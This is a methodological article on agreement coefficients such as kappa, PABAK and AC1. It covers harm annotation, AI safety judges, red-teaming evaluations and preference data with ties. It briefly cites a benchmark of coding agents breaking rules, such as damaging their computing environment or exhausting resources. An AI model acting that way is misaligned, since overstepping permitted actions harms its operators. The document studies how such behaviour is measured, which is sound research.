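The other paradox is that kappa can rise when annotators use the labels at different rates. Suppose two annotators agree that 40 responses are safe and 20 are unsafe, and disagree on another 40. If each is the stricter one on half of those 40, each marks 60 responses as safe. Chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa is 0.17. If Annotator 2 is instead the stricter one on 35 of the 40, Annotator 1 marks 75 responses as safe and Annotator 2 marks 45. Chance agreement falls to 0.475, and kappa rises to 0.24.

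The annotators agree on the same number of responses in both cases, but their standards differ more in the case with the higher kappa. If training led a strict and a lenient annotator to label the same share of responses "unsafe" without changing how often they agreed, their kappa would fall. Scott's pi, which pools the two annotators' rates, is 0.17 in both cases.

When harm is rare, a difference in how often two annotators choose "unsafe" affects kappa much less than prevalence does. For example, if they agree that 85 items are "safe" and 5 are "unsafe" but disagree on 10, kappa is 0.44 if each annotator chose "unsafe" for half of the disagreements and 0.46 if one annotator chose it for all of them.

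### Dogs' eyes and malicious prompts

A few rare cases can change kappa a lot. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analysed the verdicts of two examiners who had checked the eyes of 60 dogs before breeding and failed any eye with a severe abnormality. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%), passing 52 and failing one. Chance agreement was 86%, so kappa was only 0.18.

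Kowalska and colleagues then kept the seven disagreements but changed the agreements to 27 joint passes and 26 joint fails. Chance agreement fell to 0.50 and kappa rose to 0.77. Independent examiners with the same pass rates would have disagreed on about 8.5 eyes in the original data, so seven disagreements were only slightly better than chance. In the rebalanced data, they would have disagreed on about 30.

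Kappa for the real left eyes also depended heavily on a single animal. If the first examiner had passed the one eye that both failed, kappa would have been -0.03.

Kappa can stay high even when one category is rare, as it did for the right eyes. One examiner failed six of the 58 and the other failed seven. Each disagreement lowers kappa more when a category is rare, but the examiners disagreed on only one eye, so kappa was 0.91.

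Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, found the same pattern on a larger scale with AI judges. They gathered 6,675 prompts from eight existing sets, most of them malicious coding requests. Five language models classified each prompt as a request for runnable code or for knowledge, such as an explanation of an attack. The models did not rate harm. The table leaves out one of the eight sets because it has only ten prompts.

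| Prompt set | Prompts | Majority label is "code" | Average agreement between two judges | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 100% | 0.989 | -0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 100% | 0.975 | -0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 99.9% | 0.925 | -0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 100% | 0.850 | -0.081 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 24% | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 71% | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 39% | 0.839 | 0.664 |

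In the top four sets, the majority chose "code" for all but two of 2,948 prompts, yet every kappa is slightly negative. On RedCode, all five judges chose "code" for 100 prompts, and exactly one chose "knowledge" for each of the other 60. "Code" therefore received 92.5% of the votes, so chance agreement is 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861. Actual agreement was lower, at 0.850, because no two judges chose "knowledge" for the same prompt.

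Ranking the sets by kappa would put MalwareBench, where two judges agreed 99% of the time, far below CySecBench, where they agreed 84% of the time. Across the whole collection, kappa was 0.767, although 44% of the prompts came from the four sets with kappas near zero. The full collection contains many requests of both kinds, so when kappa is computed across all of it, consistent "code" labels on MalwareBench count as evidence that the judges can tell the two kinds apart. Merging or splitting datasets can therefore change kappa even if every label stays the same.

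### Comparing kappas from different harm datasets

The same problem affects the harm datasets described earlier. Harmful responses were much rarer in Mishra and colleagues' data than in BeaverTails, but the annotators' kappas were similar (0.664 and about 0.63).

Bland's formula gives a rough idea of what that difference could hide. If annotators are equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses and err independently, 92.57% agreement implies that Mishra and colleagues' annotators were each right about 96% of the time. The 81.68% agreement in BeaverTails implies about 90%. Under the same assumptions, about 9% of the responses in Mishra and colleagues' data were truly harmful, and the BeaverTails workers would have had a kappa of about 0.37 on a set with that share. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the tasks differed and real errors are rarely independent. They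 show that annotators of quite different accuracy can have similar kappas.

A reader therefore can't use kappa to rank datasets, or categories within one dataset, unless their shares of harmful items are similar. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations by coding agents, compared the judgments of Google's Gemini-3-Flash with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, -0.01 for damage to the computing environment, and -0.02 for exhausting its resources. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the negative values largely to rarity, since agents seldom changed system settings or ran out of time on some of the tasks. The average kappa for this judge was 0.30, which is far from its kappa in any of these three categories.

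### How sampling sets the share of harmful items

The share of harmful items in a dataset is partly a design decision. *ExpGuard* (2026), a project on moderating specialist content, took some of its prompts from logs of real conversations and used OpenAI's moderation tool to select a balanced mix of harmful and benign ones. Bland points out that kappa is higher in a sample with extra cases from a rare category than in the population the sample came from. If 1% of ordinary conversations were unsafe, the annotators with 95% accuracy would have a kappa of 0.14 on a random sample and 0.81 on a balanced one.

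The choice of topic can have the same effect. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether a chatbot had refused a request, and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict when the conversation was in another language. The judge Command-A was 99.89% consistent on requests for advice and automated decisions, but its alpha was 0.00 because the chatbot hardly ever refused them. On prompts about violence, crime and similar topics, which the chatbot often refused, Command-A was less consistent (95.97%), but its alpha was 0.91.

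In adversarial sampling, people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The share of harmful responses depends on how good the attackers are and how well the model resists them. If developers make the model safer and the same attackers try again, harmful responses become rarer, and kappa can fall even if the annotators are as accurate as before.

This may partly explain why agreement in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* was much higher for GPT-4o's responses (0.818) than for Claude Sonnet 3.5's (0.534). If each annotator is 95% accurate, kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.53 as prevalence drops from 50% to 7%, although alpha on a severity scale need not follow the same curve.

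Kappa can also fall when a search for harmful responses succeeds so often that "safe" becomes the rare label. Bland's formula gives the same value at 95% prevalence as at 5%. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), a small study of AI judges, searched for prompts that made a weak model fail, and failures made up 90 to 97% of all verdicts. Agreement was 80 to 87%, but the kappas were between -0.05 and -0.11. The dominant label can also be "tie" if annotators may call two responses equally harmful.

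Adversarial sampling changes how difficult the items are as well as what share of them is unsafe. *Paved with True Intents* kept only prompts that were hard for classifiers to label. Such a filter tends to balance the labels, which raises kappa, but it also removes the easy cases, which lowers it. Suppose annotators are right on 85% of a difficult set that is half unsafe. They agree on 74.5% of it, with a kappa of 0.49. Annotators who are right on 95% of an easier set with 5% unsafe responses have a kappa of 0.45, so kappa alone doesn't show whether a set is hard or harm in it is rare.

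Thompson and Walter recommend measuring reliability in a population that resembles the one where people will use the measurements. For harm labels, a developer who trains a model on red-team conversations needs to know how well annotators agree on those conversations, while one who wants people to review a random sample of ordinary traffic needs a test on ordinary traffic. The test on ordinary traffic has to be large, because at a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 responses would contain only about ten unsafe ones.

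## Is a low kappa on rare harms misleading?

A low kappa on a rare harm is weak evidence that the annotators were careless, but it is usually a sign that their "unsafe" labels are unreliable. Some statisticians hold that kappa is misleading whenever one label dominates, and they recommend coefficients that stay high in such data. Others hold that the low value is correct because the labels barely separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

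In one table from the previous section, two annotators both call 85 of 100 responses safe and 5 unsafe. They disagree on the other 10, with each annotator calling 5 of them unsafe. Observed agreement is 0.90 and chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is 0.44.

### PABAK and AC1

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. It sets chance agreement at 0.5 however often the annotators use each label:

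PABAK = (p_o - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 2p_o - 1 = 0.80.

Byrt and colleagues also defined two indices, which Shankar and Bangdiwala describe. The prevalence index (PI) is the share of joint "safe" labels minus the share of joint "unsafe" labels, here 0.85 - 0.05 = 0.80. The bias index (BI) compares the two kinds of split and is zero when both annotators say "unsafe" equally often, as they do here. Kappa follows from PABAK and these indices:

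kappa = (PABAK - PI² + BI²)/(1 - PI² + BI²) = (0.80 - 0.64)/(1 - 0.64) = 0.44.

When both indices are zero, the formula reduces to PABAK, so PABAK is the kappa the annotators would have had if their 90 agreements had been split evenly between the two labels. It contains no more information than observed agreement because it only rescales p_o. Byrt and colleagues advised researchers who report kappa to include both indices.

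The statistician Kilem Gwet took a different route. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of his handbook, he presents his coefficient AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative to the unstable Kappa coefficient". Gwet supposes that annotators are certain about some responses and toss a fair coin for the rest. When at least one of them tosses a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of responses that involve a coin toss. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet approximates it as 4r(1 - r), where r is the average rate at which the two annotators say "unsafe". This gives

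p_e = 2r(1 - r) = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18,

AC1 = (0.90 - 0.18)/(1 - 0.18) = 0.88.

The approximation treats an even split between labels as a sign of guessing. If annotators call half the responses unsafe, it counts every response as a coin toss, even if half really are unsafe and the annotators could easily tell which. If they call 1% unsafe, it counts only 4% as coin tosses.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2r(1 - r) is also the rate at which two independent annotators would disagree. Kappa compares the observed agreement of 0.90 with an expected agreement of 0.82, while AC1 compares the same 0.90 with an expected disagreement of 0.18. If observed agreement stays the same and one label becomes rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

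Supporters of AC1 point to cases where kappa looks absurd. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. One pair of raters saw eight patients, agreed that seven did not have avoidant personality disorder and disagreed about the eighth. Their agreement was 88%, but kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.86. Wongpakaran and colleagues argue that clinicians need confidence in their diagnoses and that a coefficient close to the percentage of agreement serves them better.

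A kappa of zero does seem too low for one disagreement, but an AC1 of 0.86 is no evidence that these raters could recognise the disorder, because they never agreed that anyone had it. Eight patients are too few to show whether they could.

### The case for kappa

Defenders of kappa reply that labels really become less informative when a category is rare, so a useful coefficient should fall. In 1979, Kraemer treated kappa as a reliability coefficient, which should fall when items differ less. *Kappa and base rates*, an article on diagnostic agreement, draws on that analysis. In 2000, Hoehler examined the effects of prevalence using sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which a test gets positive and negative cases right. In the example above, treating one annotator's labels as a test for the other's gives a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of only 50%.

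The loss of information matters when researchers use the labels to compare how common something is in two groups. A standard measure for this is the odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. Random labelling errors pull the ratio towards 1, and Thompson and Walter show that, under certain conditions, kappa indicates how strong the pull is.

Suppose an annotator labels 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe responses correctly, and the labels are used to compare two models. If half of one model's responses and a third of the other's are unsafe, the true odds ratio is 2, and the labels give 1.86. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the true odds ratio is still about 2, but the labels give only 1.16, so most of the difference between the models is lost. With equal numbers of responses from each model, two such annotators would have a kappa of about 0.81 in the first comparison and 0.20 in the second.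 Their AC1 would rise from 0.81 to 0.89, even though the second set of labels is far worse for comparing the models.

Vach and Gerke add two extreme cases. Two annotators who each call 90% of responses safe must agree on at least 80%, because each calls only ten in a hundred unsafe and they can disagree on at most twenty. Even at that minimum, where they never call the same response unsafe, AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is -0.11. AC1 can also approach 1 when the annotators' labels are unrelated. If two annotators each flag one response in a hundred at random, their AC1 is 0.98 and their kappa is 0.

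In their view, critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, since any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as agreement. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale. They object mainly to people urging researchers to switch to AC1 while keeping the verbal grades devised for kappa, a practice they call "an attempt of whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

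### Agreement on each label

Cicchetti and Feinstein, who helped to make the paradoxes of kappa famous, proposed in 1990 to report agreement on each label separately. For "unsafe", the formula is

agreement on "unsafe" = 2a/(2a + d) = 10/(10 + 10) = 0.50,

where a is the number of responses that both annotators call unsafe and d is the number on which they split. The same formula with the 85 joint "safe" labels gives 170/180 = 0.94. If one of the annotators, picked at random, calls a response unsafe, there is an even chance that the other does too. Machine learning researchers know the same quantity as the F1 score.

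Applying every coefficient to the three tables from the previous section shows how much a single number can hide:

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on "safe" | Agreement on "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | -0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

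From the top row of the table to the bottom, agreement on "unsafe" falls from 0.90 to zero, while PABAK stays the same and AC1 rises. Both coefficients track the "safe" labels, which make up most of the data in the lower rows. Either can measure how often the annotators give the same label, though the plain percentage is easier to understand. Checking whether "unsafe" means the same thing to both annotators requires the last column or kappa.

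In any table with two labels, correcting either of the separate agreement figures for chance gives kappa. In the middle row, annotators who labelled independently at the same rates would match on 10% of their "unsafe" labels and 90% of their "safe" ones. The corrected figures are (0.50 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) = 0.44 for "unsafe" and (0.944 - 0.90)/(1 - 0.90) = 0.44 for "safe". Although agreement is high on "safe" and low on "unsafe", both figures are therefore 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

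Reporting agreement separately for "safe" and "unsafe" labels resolves much of the dispute. Critics of kappa are right that 0.44 hides very consistent "safe" labels, and defenders are right that it reflects a real weakness in the "unsafe" ones. The separate figures, 0.94 and 0.50, show both facts without requiring a choice about how to model chance agreement. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends separate figures for a similar reason. A clinician wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis, and the answer can be very different for positive and negative diagnoses.

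Separate figures have limits too. Only 15 responses in the middle row received an "unsafe" label from anyone, so the 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.74. Agreement on "unsafe" also depends on prevalence, so it is no better than kappa for ranking annotators who worked on different datasets.

### Five ways to miss 48 harmful responses

A study of automatic evaluators from November 2026 shows what is at stake when harm is rare. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators taken from earlier red-teaming papers on the same responses from two Llama models under attack. The first author labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and marked 48 as harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool compares with those labels as follows:

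| | Tool: harmful | Tool: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: harmful | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Annotator: not harmful | 45 | 947 | 992 |
| Total | 58 | 982 | 1,040 |

The tool and the annotator agree on 960 responses, or 92%. Chance agreement is 0.903, so kappa is (0.923 - 0.903)/(1 - 0.903) = 0.21. A program that answered "not harmful" every time would agree with the annotator on 992 responses, or 95%.

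Wan and colleagues report how many errors of each kind four of the evaluators made. The next table shows those counts and the figures calculated from them, and adds the program that never flags anything. Lexical matching counts a response as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase.

| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed | Other responses flagged | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "harmful" |
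|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Lexical matching | 7 | 27 | 97% | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97% | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Always "not harmful" | 48 | 0 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The program that never flags anything scores higher than OpenAI's tool on both AC1 and PABAK (0.91 versus 0.85 on PABAK). Kappa and agreement on "harmful" rank this useless program last.

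Rarity alone can't explain the tool's kappa of 0.21. All the evaluators judged the same responses, and the best of them, a GPT-4o judge whose prompt stated criteria for harm, reached 0.81. The tool's errors also had two identifiable causes, which a researcher would have overlooked by blaming the low kappa on the prevalence paradox. The tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed answered requests for fake news and similar material. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

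Disagreements about rare harms can change a study's conclusions. According to OpenAI's tool, attacks succeeded on 7.7% of one model's responses and 3.5% of the other's, which suggests a large difference in safety. Based on the annotator's labels, the rates were 5.0% and 4.2%.

Nearly all the agreement came from easy cases. The eight evaluators unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. The remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had marked as harmful. A coefficient that rewards agreement on the 918 is a poor measure of agreement on the responses that determine whether an attack has worked.

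Changing the cutoff for harm can also lower kappa sharply while barely changing observed agreement. One GPT-4o judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Its kappa with the annotator was 0.65 when Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as harmful, but 0.31 when they counted only scores of 5. Based on the published rates, observed agreement fell by only about one percentage point, from 97% to 96%.

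Agreement on "harmful" can also hide differences between methods, because it combines misses and false alarms. Lexical matching and the HarmBench classifier have similar values (0.71 and 0.67), but lexical matching missed 7 harmful responses while the classifier missed 21. Reporting misses and false alarms separately is more informative when one set of labels serves as the reference.

The reference here is one person's judgement. Wan and colleagues point out that another annotator, or another definition of harm, could have produced different labels. The figures therefore measure how closely each tool matches one stated criterion, and a low kappa may reflect a tool applying a different criterion as well as making mistakes.

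### The dispute in content analysis

Content analysts have argued about the same coefficients, but mostly about how coders behave when they are unsure. Zhao, Liu and Deng's 2013 critique, *Assumptions Behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, describes how coders would have to behave for each of 22 coefficients to make the right correction. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, restate the argument using two coders who each draw a marble before labelling an item. The coders label at random if the colours match and honestly if they differ.

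If 90% of the marbles stand for "safe" and 10% for "unsafe", the colours match on 82 of 100 draws, which is the chance agreement (p_e) in the example at the start. On this reading, kappa is right only if coders guess on 82% of responses. Real coders try to be accurate and guess only when an item is hard, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that chance agreement should depend on difficulty. A defender of kappa can answer that p_e was only meant as a baseline.

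The 2022 study tested the critique experimentally. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest, and the researchers knew the right answers. Nearly all guesses would be for one of the two longest bars, so two people who guessed should agree on a wrong answer as often as on a right one. The researchers therefore doubled the rate of agreement on wrong answers to get the true chance agreement, and subtracted that from observed agreement to get the true reliability. They assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgements. The sessions varied in difficulty, in the number of categories and in how unevenly the right answers were distributed.

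| Distribution of right answers | True reliability | Observed agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 75/25 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99/1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

Kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha all did badly by this standard, with almost identical results. Each accounted for 31% of the variation in true reliability between sessions, compared with 72% for AC1 and 84% for plain observed agreement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers could subtract about 15 percentage points from observed agreement to get a crude estimate of reliability.

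The experiment is good evidence that kappa does not measure how often people agree for the right reasons, but weaker evidence that kappa misleads about rare categories, because the standard gives every correct agreement equal weight, whatever its category. People who are right 81% of the time on a two-way choice, with independent errors, agree on 69% of items, as in the table. If only 1% of items belong to the rare category, each person will still assign about 20% of items to it, and only 4% of those assignments will be correct. When one person chooses the rare category, the other will agree 22% of the time, compared with 20% if their labels were unrelated, so a kappa close to zero describes those labels well.

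The suggested 15-point discount has the same weakness. With it, the program that never flags anything would have a reliability of 80% on the November 2026 data.

Harm annotation also differs from the bar-judging experiment, in which participants had no idea how common each answer was. Annotators who read mostly harmless conversations soon learn that harm is rare, and may choose "safe" when they are unsure. Their guesses would then agree more often as harm became rarer, much as kappa assumes. Zhao and colleagues suggest further research on such expectations, and caution that visual judgements don't represent every task.

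Krippendorff answered the 2013 critique in *A Dissenting View on So-Called Paradoxes of Reliability Coefficients*. He has long held that reliability data must contain variation, because coders who use only one label give no evidence that they can tell the categories apart. Feng and Zhao responded in 2016 with *Do Not Force Agreement*. In the subtitle of their 2018 article, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, Zhao, Feng, Liu and Deng object to "redefining reliability", and the dispute is largely about what reliability means.

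If two annotators mark all 100 responses safe, their agreement is perfect and AC1 is 1, but kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. If reliability means agreement, these annotators are perfectly reliable. Krippendorff would say the labels can't show whether they are reliable, because two people who marked everything safe without reading it would produce the same data as two careful readers of a harmless set. His sense of reliability is more useful for harmlessness data, because a model trained on the labels has to learn what separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

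### How AI papers choose a coefficient

Researchers can compute several measures of agreement from the same labels and then decide which to believe. *Move Fast and Mend Things* at least reports three side by side. Two researchers checked 100 AI-written summaries of social media posts about AI harms. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a summary was complete, with a kappa of 0.19 and an AC1 of 0.92. For factual accuracy, agreement was 92%, kappa 0.29 and AC1 0.91. The paper attributes the low kappas to the prevalence paradox and concludes that agreement was consistently strong.

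The published figures are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. Both researchers judged one summary incomplete, and just one of them did so for each of seven others, so agreement on "incomplete" was 2/9, or 0.22. Both found factual errors in two summaries, and just one of them did in each of another eight, so agreement on factual errors was 4/12, or 0.33.

Whether the disagreement matters depends on how the labels are used. The paper uses them to estimate how many summaries are factual. The answer is between 90% and 98%, whichever researcher was right about each disputed case, so the disagreement has little effect on that estimate. But anyone who wanted to train a classifier to find the faulty summaries would have almost no examples that the researchers agreed were faulty.

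*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for bias in economic advice, uses PABAK to measure agreement between two bilingual speakers who checked prompts written in a mixture of Hindi and English. It reports values of 0.97 to 1.00 and calls this "almost-perfect" agreement. A value of 0.97 means the two speakers gave the same verdict 98.5% of the time. That is reassuring if the prompts were good, but two reviewers who approved every prompt without reading it would have scored 1.00.

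Landis and Koch devised a verbal scale for kappa whose top grade is "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable, so the scale is unsuitable for AC1. Researchers use it for AC1 anyway. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which examines a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, applied one scale to both coefficients and relied on AC1 and observed agreement wherever kappa and AC1 conflicted. Under that rule, the completeness labels in the social media study, which have a kappa of 0.19, would move from "slight" agreement to "almost perfect".

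Averaging across many categories of harm can make agreement look better than it is, even when the coefficient is kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes a method for items that can belong to several categories at once. The method adds up p_o - p_e over all the categories and divides the total by the sum of 1 - p_e. A rare category has a p_e close to 1, so it adds very little to either sum. If annotators have a kappa of 0.80 on a harm present in half the responses and 0.10 on one present in 1%, the pooled value is 0.77, while the simple average is 0.45. The method allows researchers to give important categories more weight, so a developer could count a rare but severe harm more heavily.

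Publishing the counts removes most of the temptation to pick a flattering agreement statistic. With two annotators and two labels, there are only four counts: both safe, both unsafe, and one for each way the annotators can disagree. A reader can use them to calculate kappa, PABAK, AC1 and the agreement on each label, and to see how few "unsafe" labels the result depends on.

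## What happens when the two responses are equally harmful?

When two responses are equally harmful, the comparison has no right answer, and annotators who must pick one will agree about half the time. Such pairs are common in harmlessness data because one prompt often produces two refusals or two harmful replies. Low agreement may therefore result from many ties rather than from annotators' conflicting views of harm.

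### How often both responses are safe or both unsafe

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected safety preferences for its chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, often an adversarial one, chose between two replies, and labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. In 18% of pairs the preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, so pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply probably made up slightly more than 18% before that step.

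These shares imply that 44% of the replies were unsafe. If the two replies to a prompt had been unrelated, about 49% of pairs would have contained one safe and one unsafe reply. The actual share was much lower, presumably because a prompt that draws one unsafe reply tends to draw another. This was despite Meta's attempt to make the replies differ by sampling them from two versions of the model with varying amounts of randomness. Bai and colleagues explain that in Anthropic's project, both replies could come from the same model.

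An annotator can still prefer one of two responses that have the same safety label. If a user asks for a scam email, a vague outline and a finished message might both be labeled unsafe, though the finished message could do more harm. When both replies are safe, such as a curt refusal and a patient explanation of where to find help, the choice has little to do with harm. Touvron and colleagues found that mixing 10% helpfulness data into the training set of their safety reward model was especially useful for pairs with two safe replies, which suggests that annotators chose between them partly on helpfulness.

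Meta's annotators could not answer "tie". They had to pick the better reply and then rate how much better it was, on a scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The safety reward model matched their choice on 94.3% of pairs rated "significantly better", 76.3% of those rated "better", 65.7% of those rated "slightly better" and 55.3% of those rated "negligibly better / unsure". Across all pairs, it matched 64.5%.

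If the overall figure counts every test pair equally, at most 24% of the pairs were "significantly better", even assuming every other pair was in the weakest class. Touvron and colleagues add that annotators also agreed more often when the replies were more distinct. They argue that accuracy on distinct replies matters most for improving the assistant. If they are right, the 64.5% understates how useful the reward model was.

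### One set of opinions, three kappas

Researchers can record ties as a separate answer, drop them, or force annotators to choose one response. How they handle ties can change kappa more than any difference between two groups of annotators.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses and can answer "A", "B" or "tie". They both call the same 60 pairs ties and pick the same winner in 20. In the remaining 20, one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, so they never pick opposite winners.

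| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "tie" as a third answer | 100 | 0.80 | 0.535 | 0.57 |
| Drop every pair that either annotator calls a tie | 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Force a choice, with coin flips for ties | 100 | about 0.60 | 0.50 | about 0.20 |

If the annotators in the top row are equally likely to be the one who calls a tie, and A and B win equally often, each annotator answers "tie" 70 times and "A" and "B" 15 times each. Chance agreement is then 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535, and kappa is (0.80 - 0.535)/(1 - 0.535) = 0.57.

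Dropping the ties leaves only the 20 pairs on which both annotators picked the same winner, so agreement is perfect. With a forced choice, at least one annotator chooses at random on the other 80 pairs, and the two answers match on about 40 of them, for a total of about 60 matches. Because these choices are random, kappa on a single set of 100 pairs could easily be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.38.

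All three values are correct. A developer who trains on forced choices should look at the 0.20, because it describes the labels the reward model will receive. The annotators never contradicted each other about which response was worse, so the 0.20 is not evidence that they see harm differently. The 1.00 reflects this lack of contradiction but does not show that four fifths of the pairs are missing. Dsouza and Kovatchev's lenient count, which treats "no preference" as compatible with any answer, would also give 100% agreement here.

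### How forced ties pull agreement towards 50%

The forced-choice row is an example of a simple mixture:

agreement = (1 - t) × agreement on clear pairs + t × 0.5,

where t is the share of forced ties, meaning pairs on which at least one annotator chooses at random. In the example, t is 0.80 and agreement on clear pairs is 1, so the result is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. When each response is equally likely to win, kappa shrinks in proportion:

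kappa = (1 - t) × kappa on clear pairs.

The formula can't be used to work out both the share of ties and how often annotators agree on clear pairs from the overall agreement rate alone. Agreement of 63% could mean that annotators agree on 90% of clear pairs and about two thirds of all pairs are ties, that they agree on 75% of clear pairs and about half are ties, or that they agree on 63% of pairs and none are ties. Better instructions might help in the last case but would do nothing for pairs that really are equal. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how many ties there were.

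The 0.5 in the formula is based on the assumption that annotators break ties independently and at random. In practice they may share a habit, such as favouring the politer of two refusals. If 60% of pairs are ties and annotators agree on 90% of the rest, random tie-breaking gives overall agreement of 66%. A shared habit that makes them agree on 70% of the ties raises it to 78%.

The extra agreement is about politeness, though the higher figure would make the data look better. Such agreement on ties can be worse for training than disagreement, because a reward model trained on those labels would learn that polite responses are less harmful and might then score a courteous recipe for poison too highly.

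### What Anthropic's dataset leaves out

A worker in Anthropic's red-teaming interface had to pick one reply even if both were refusals. Dropping the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, removes many arbitrary choices from the training data. It also removes some slight but real preferences, and a cautious worker who often chose the weakest preference rating would have more comparisons dropped than a more confident worker.

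Only one worker judged each pair, so that worker's sense of what counts as a tie decided which pairs stayed. Applied to the 100 pairs above, this rule would keep the 30 for which Annotator 1 names a winner. Annotator 2 agrees on 20 of them and sees ties in the other 10. If Annotator 2 had to pick a winner in those 10, the two would agree on about 25 of the 30 pairs, or 83%. Kappa would be 0.67, whereas the same opinions gave 0.20, 0.57 and 1.00 earlier.

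Forced choices by the workers are unlikely to explain the low agreement, 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its workers. The sample came from the filtered data, so the workers had stated more than a minimal preference on every pair in it. Either the researchers saw ties where the workers had a preference, or the two groups often preferred different responses.

Because of the filter, people using the data can't tell how often a red-teaming conversation produced two replies of similar harmfulness, and the reward model is trained on few pairs that deserve nearly equal scores. Other developers have made similar choices. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses in one stage of training, and that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 trained on only the most and least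 preferred of several responses.

### Two models that give ties a probability

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, so it predicts that one response will win even when both have equal scores. Statisticians extended the model to allow ties decades ago, and Chen and colleagues describe the two best-known versions. As before, p_A and p_B are the strengths of the two responses, where p = exp(r), and d is the score gap r_A - r_B.

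Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold:

P(A beats B) = p_A/(p_A + k p_B),

P(tie) = (k² - 1) p_A p_B / [(p_A + k p_B)(p_B + k p_A)].

The constant k is at least 1, and a larger k means more ties. If d is A's score minus B's, the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + exp(-(d - log k))). This is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by log k, so when k is above 1, A needs a larger lead to win as often as it would under Bradley-Terry.

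Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. The ratio between the two responses' chances of winning should stay at p_A/p_B, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(A beats B) = p_A/(p_A + p_B + 2v√(p_A p_B)),

P(tie) = 2v√(p_A p_B)/(p_A + p_B + 2v√(p_A p_B)).

With k = 1 or v = 0, ties disappear and both models become Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues used k = 3 and v = 1, so two responses with equal scores tie half the time. In both models, ties become rarer as the score gap grows.

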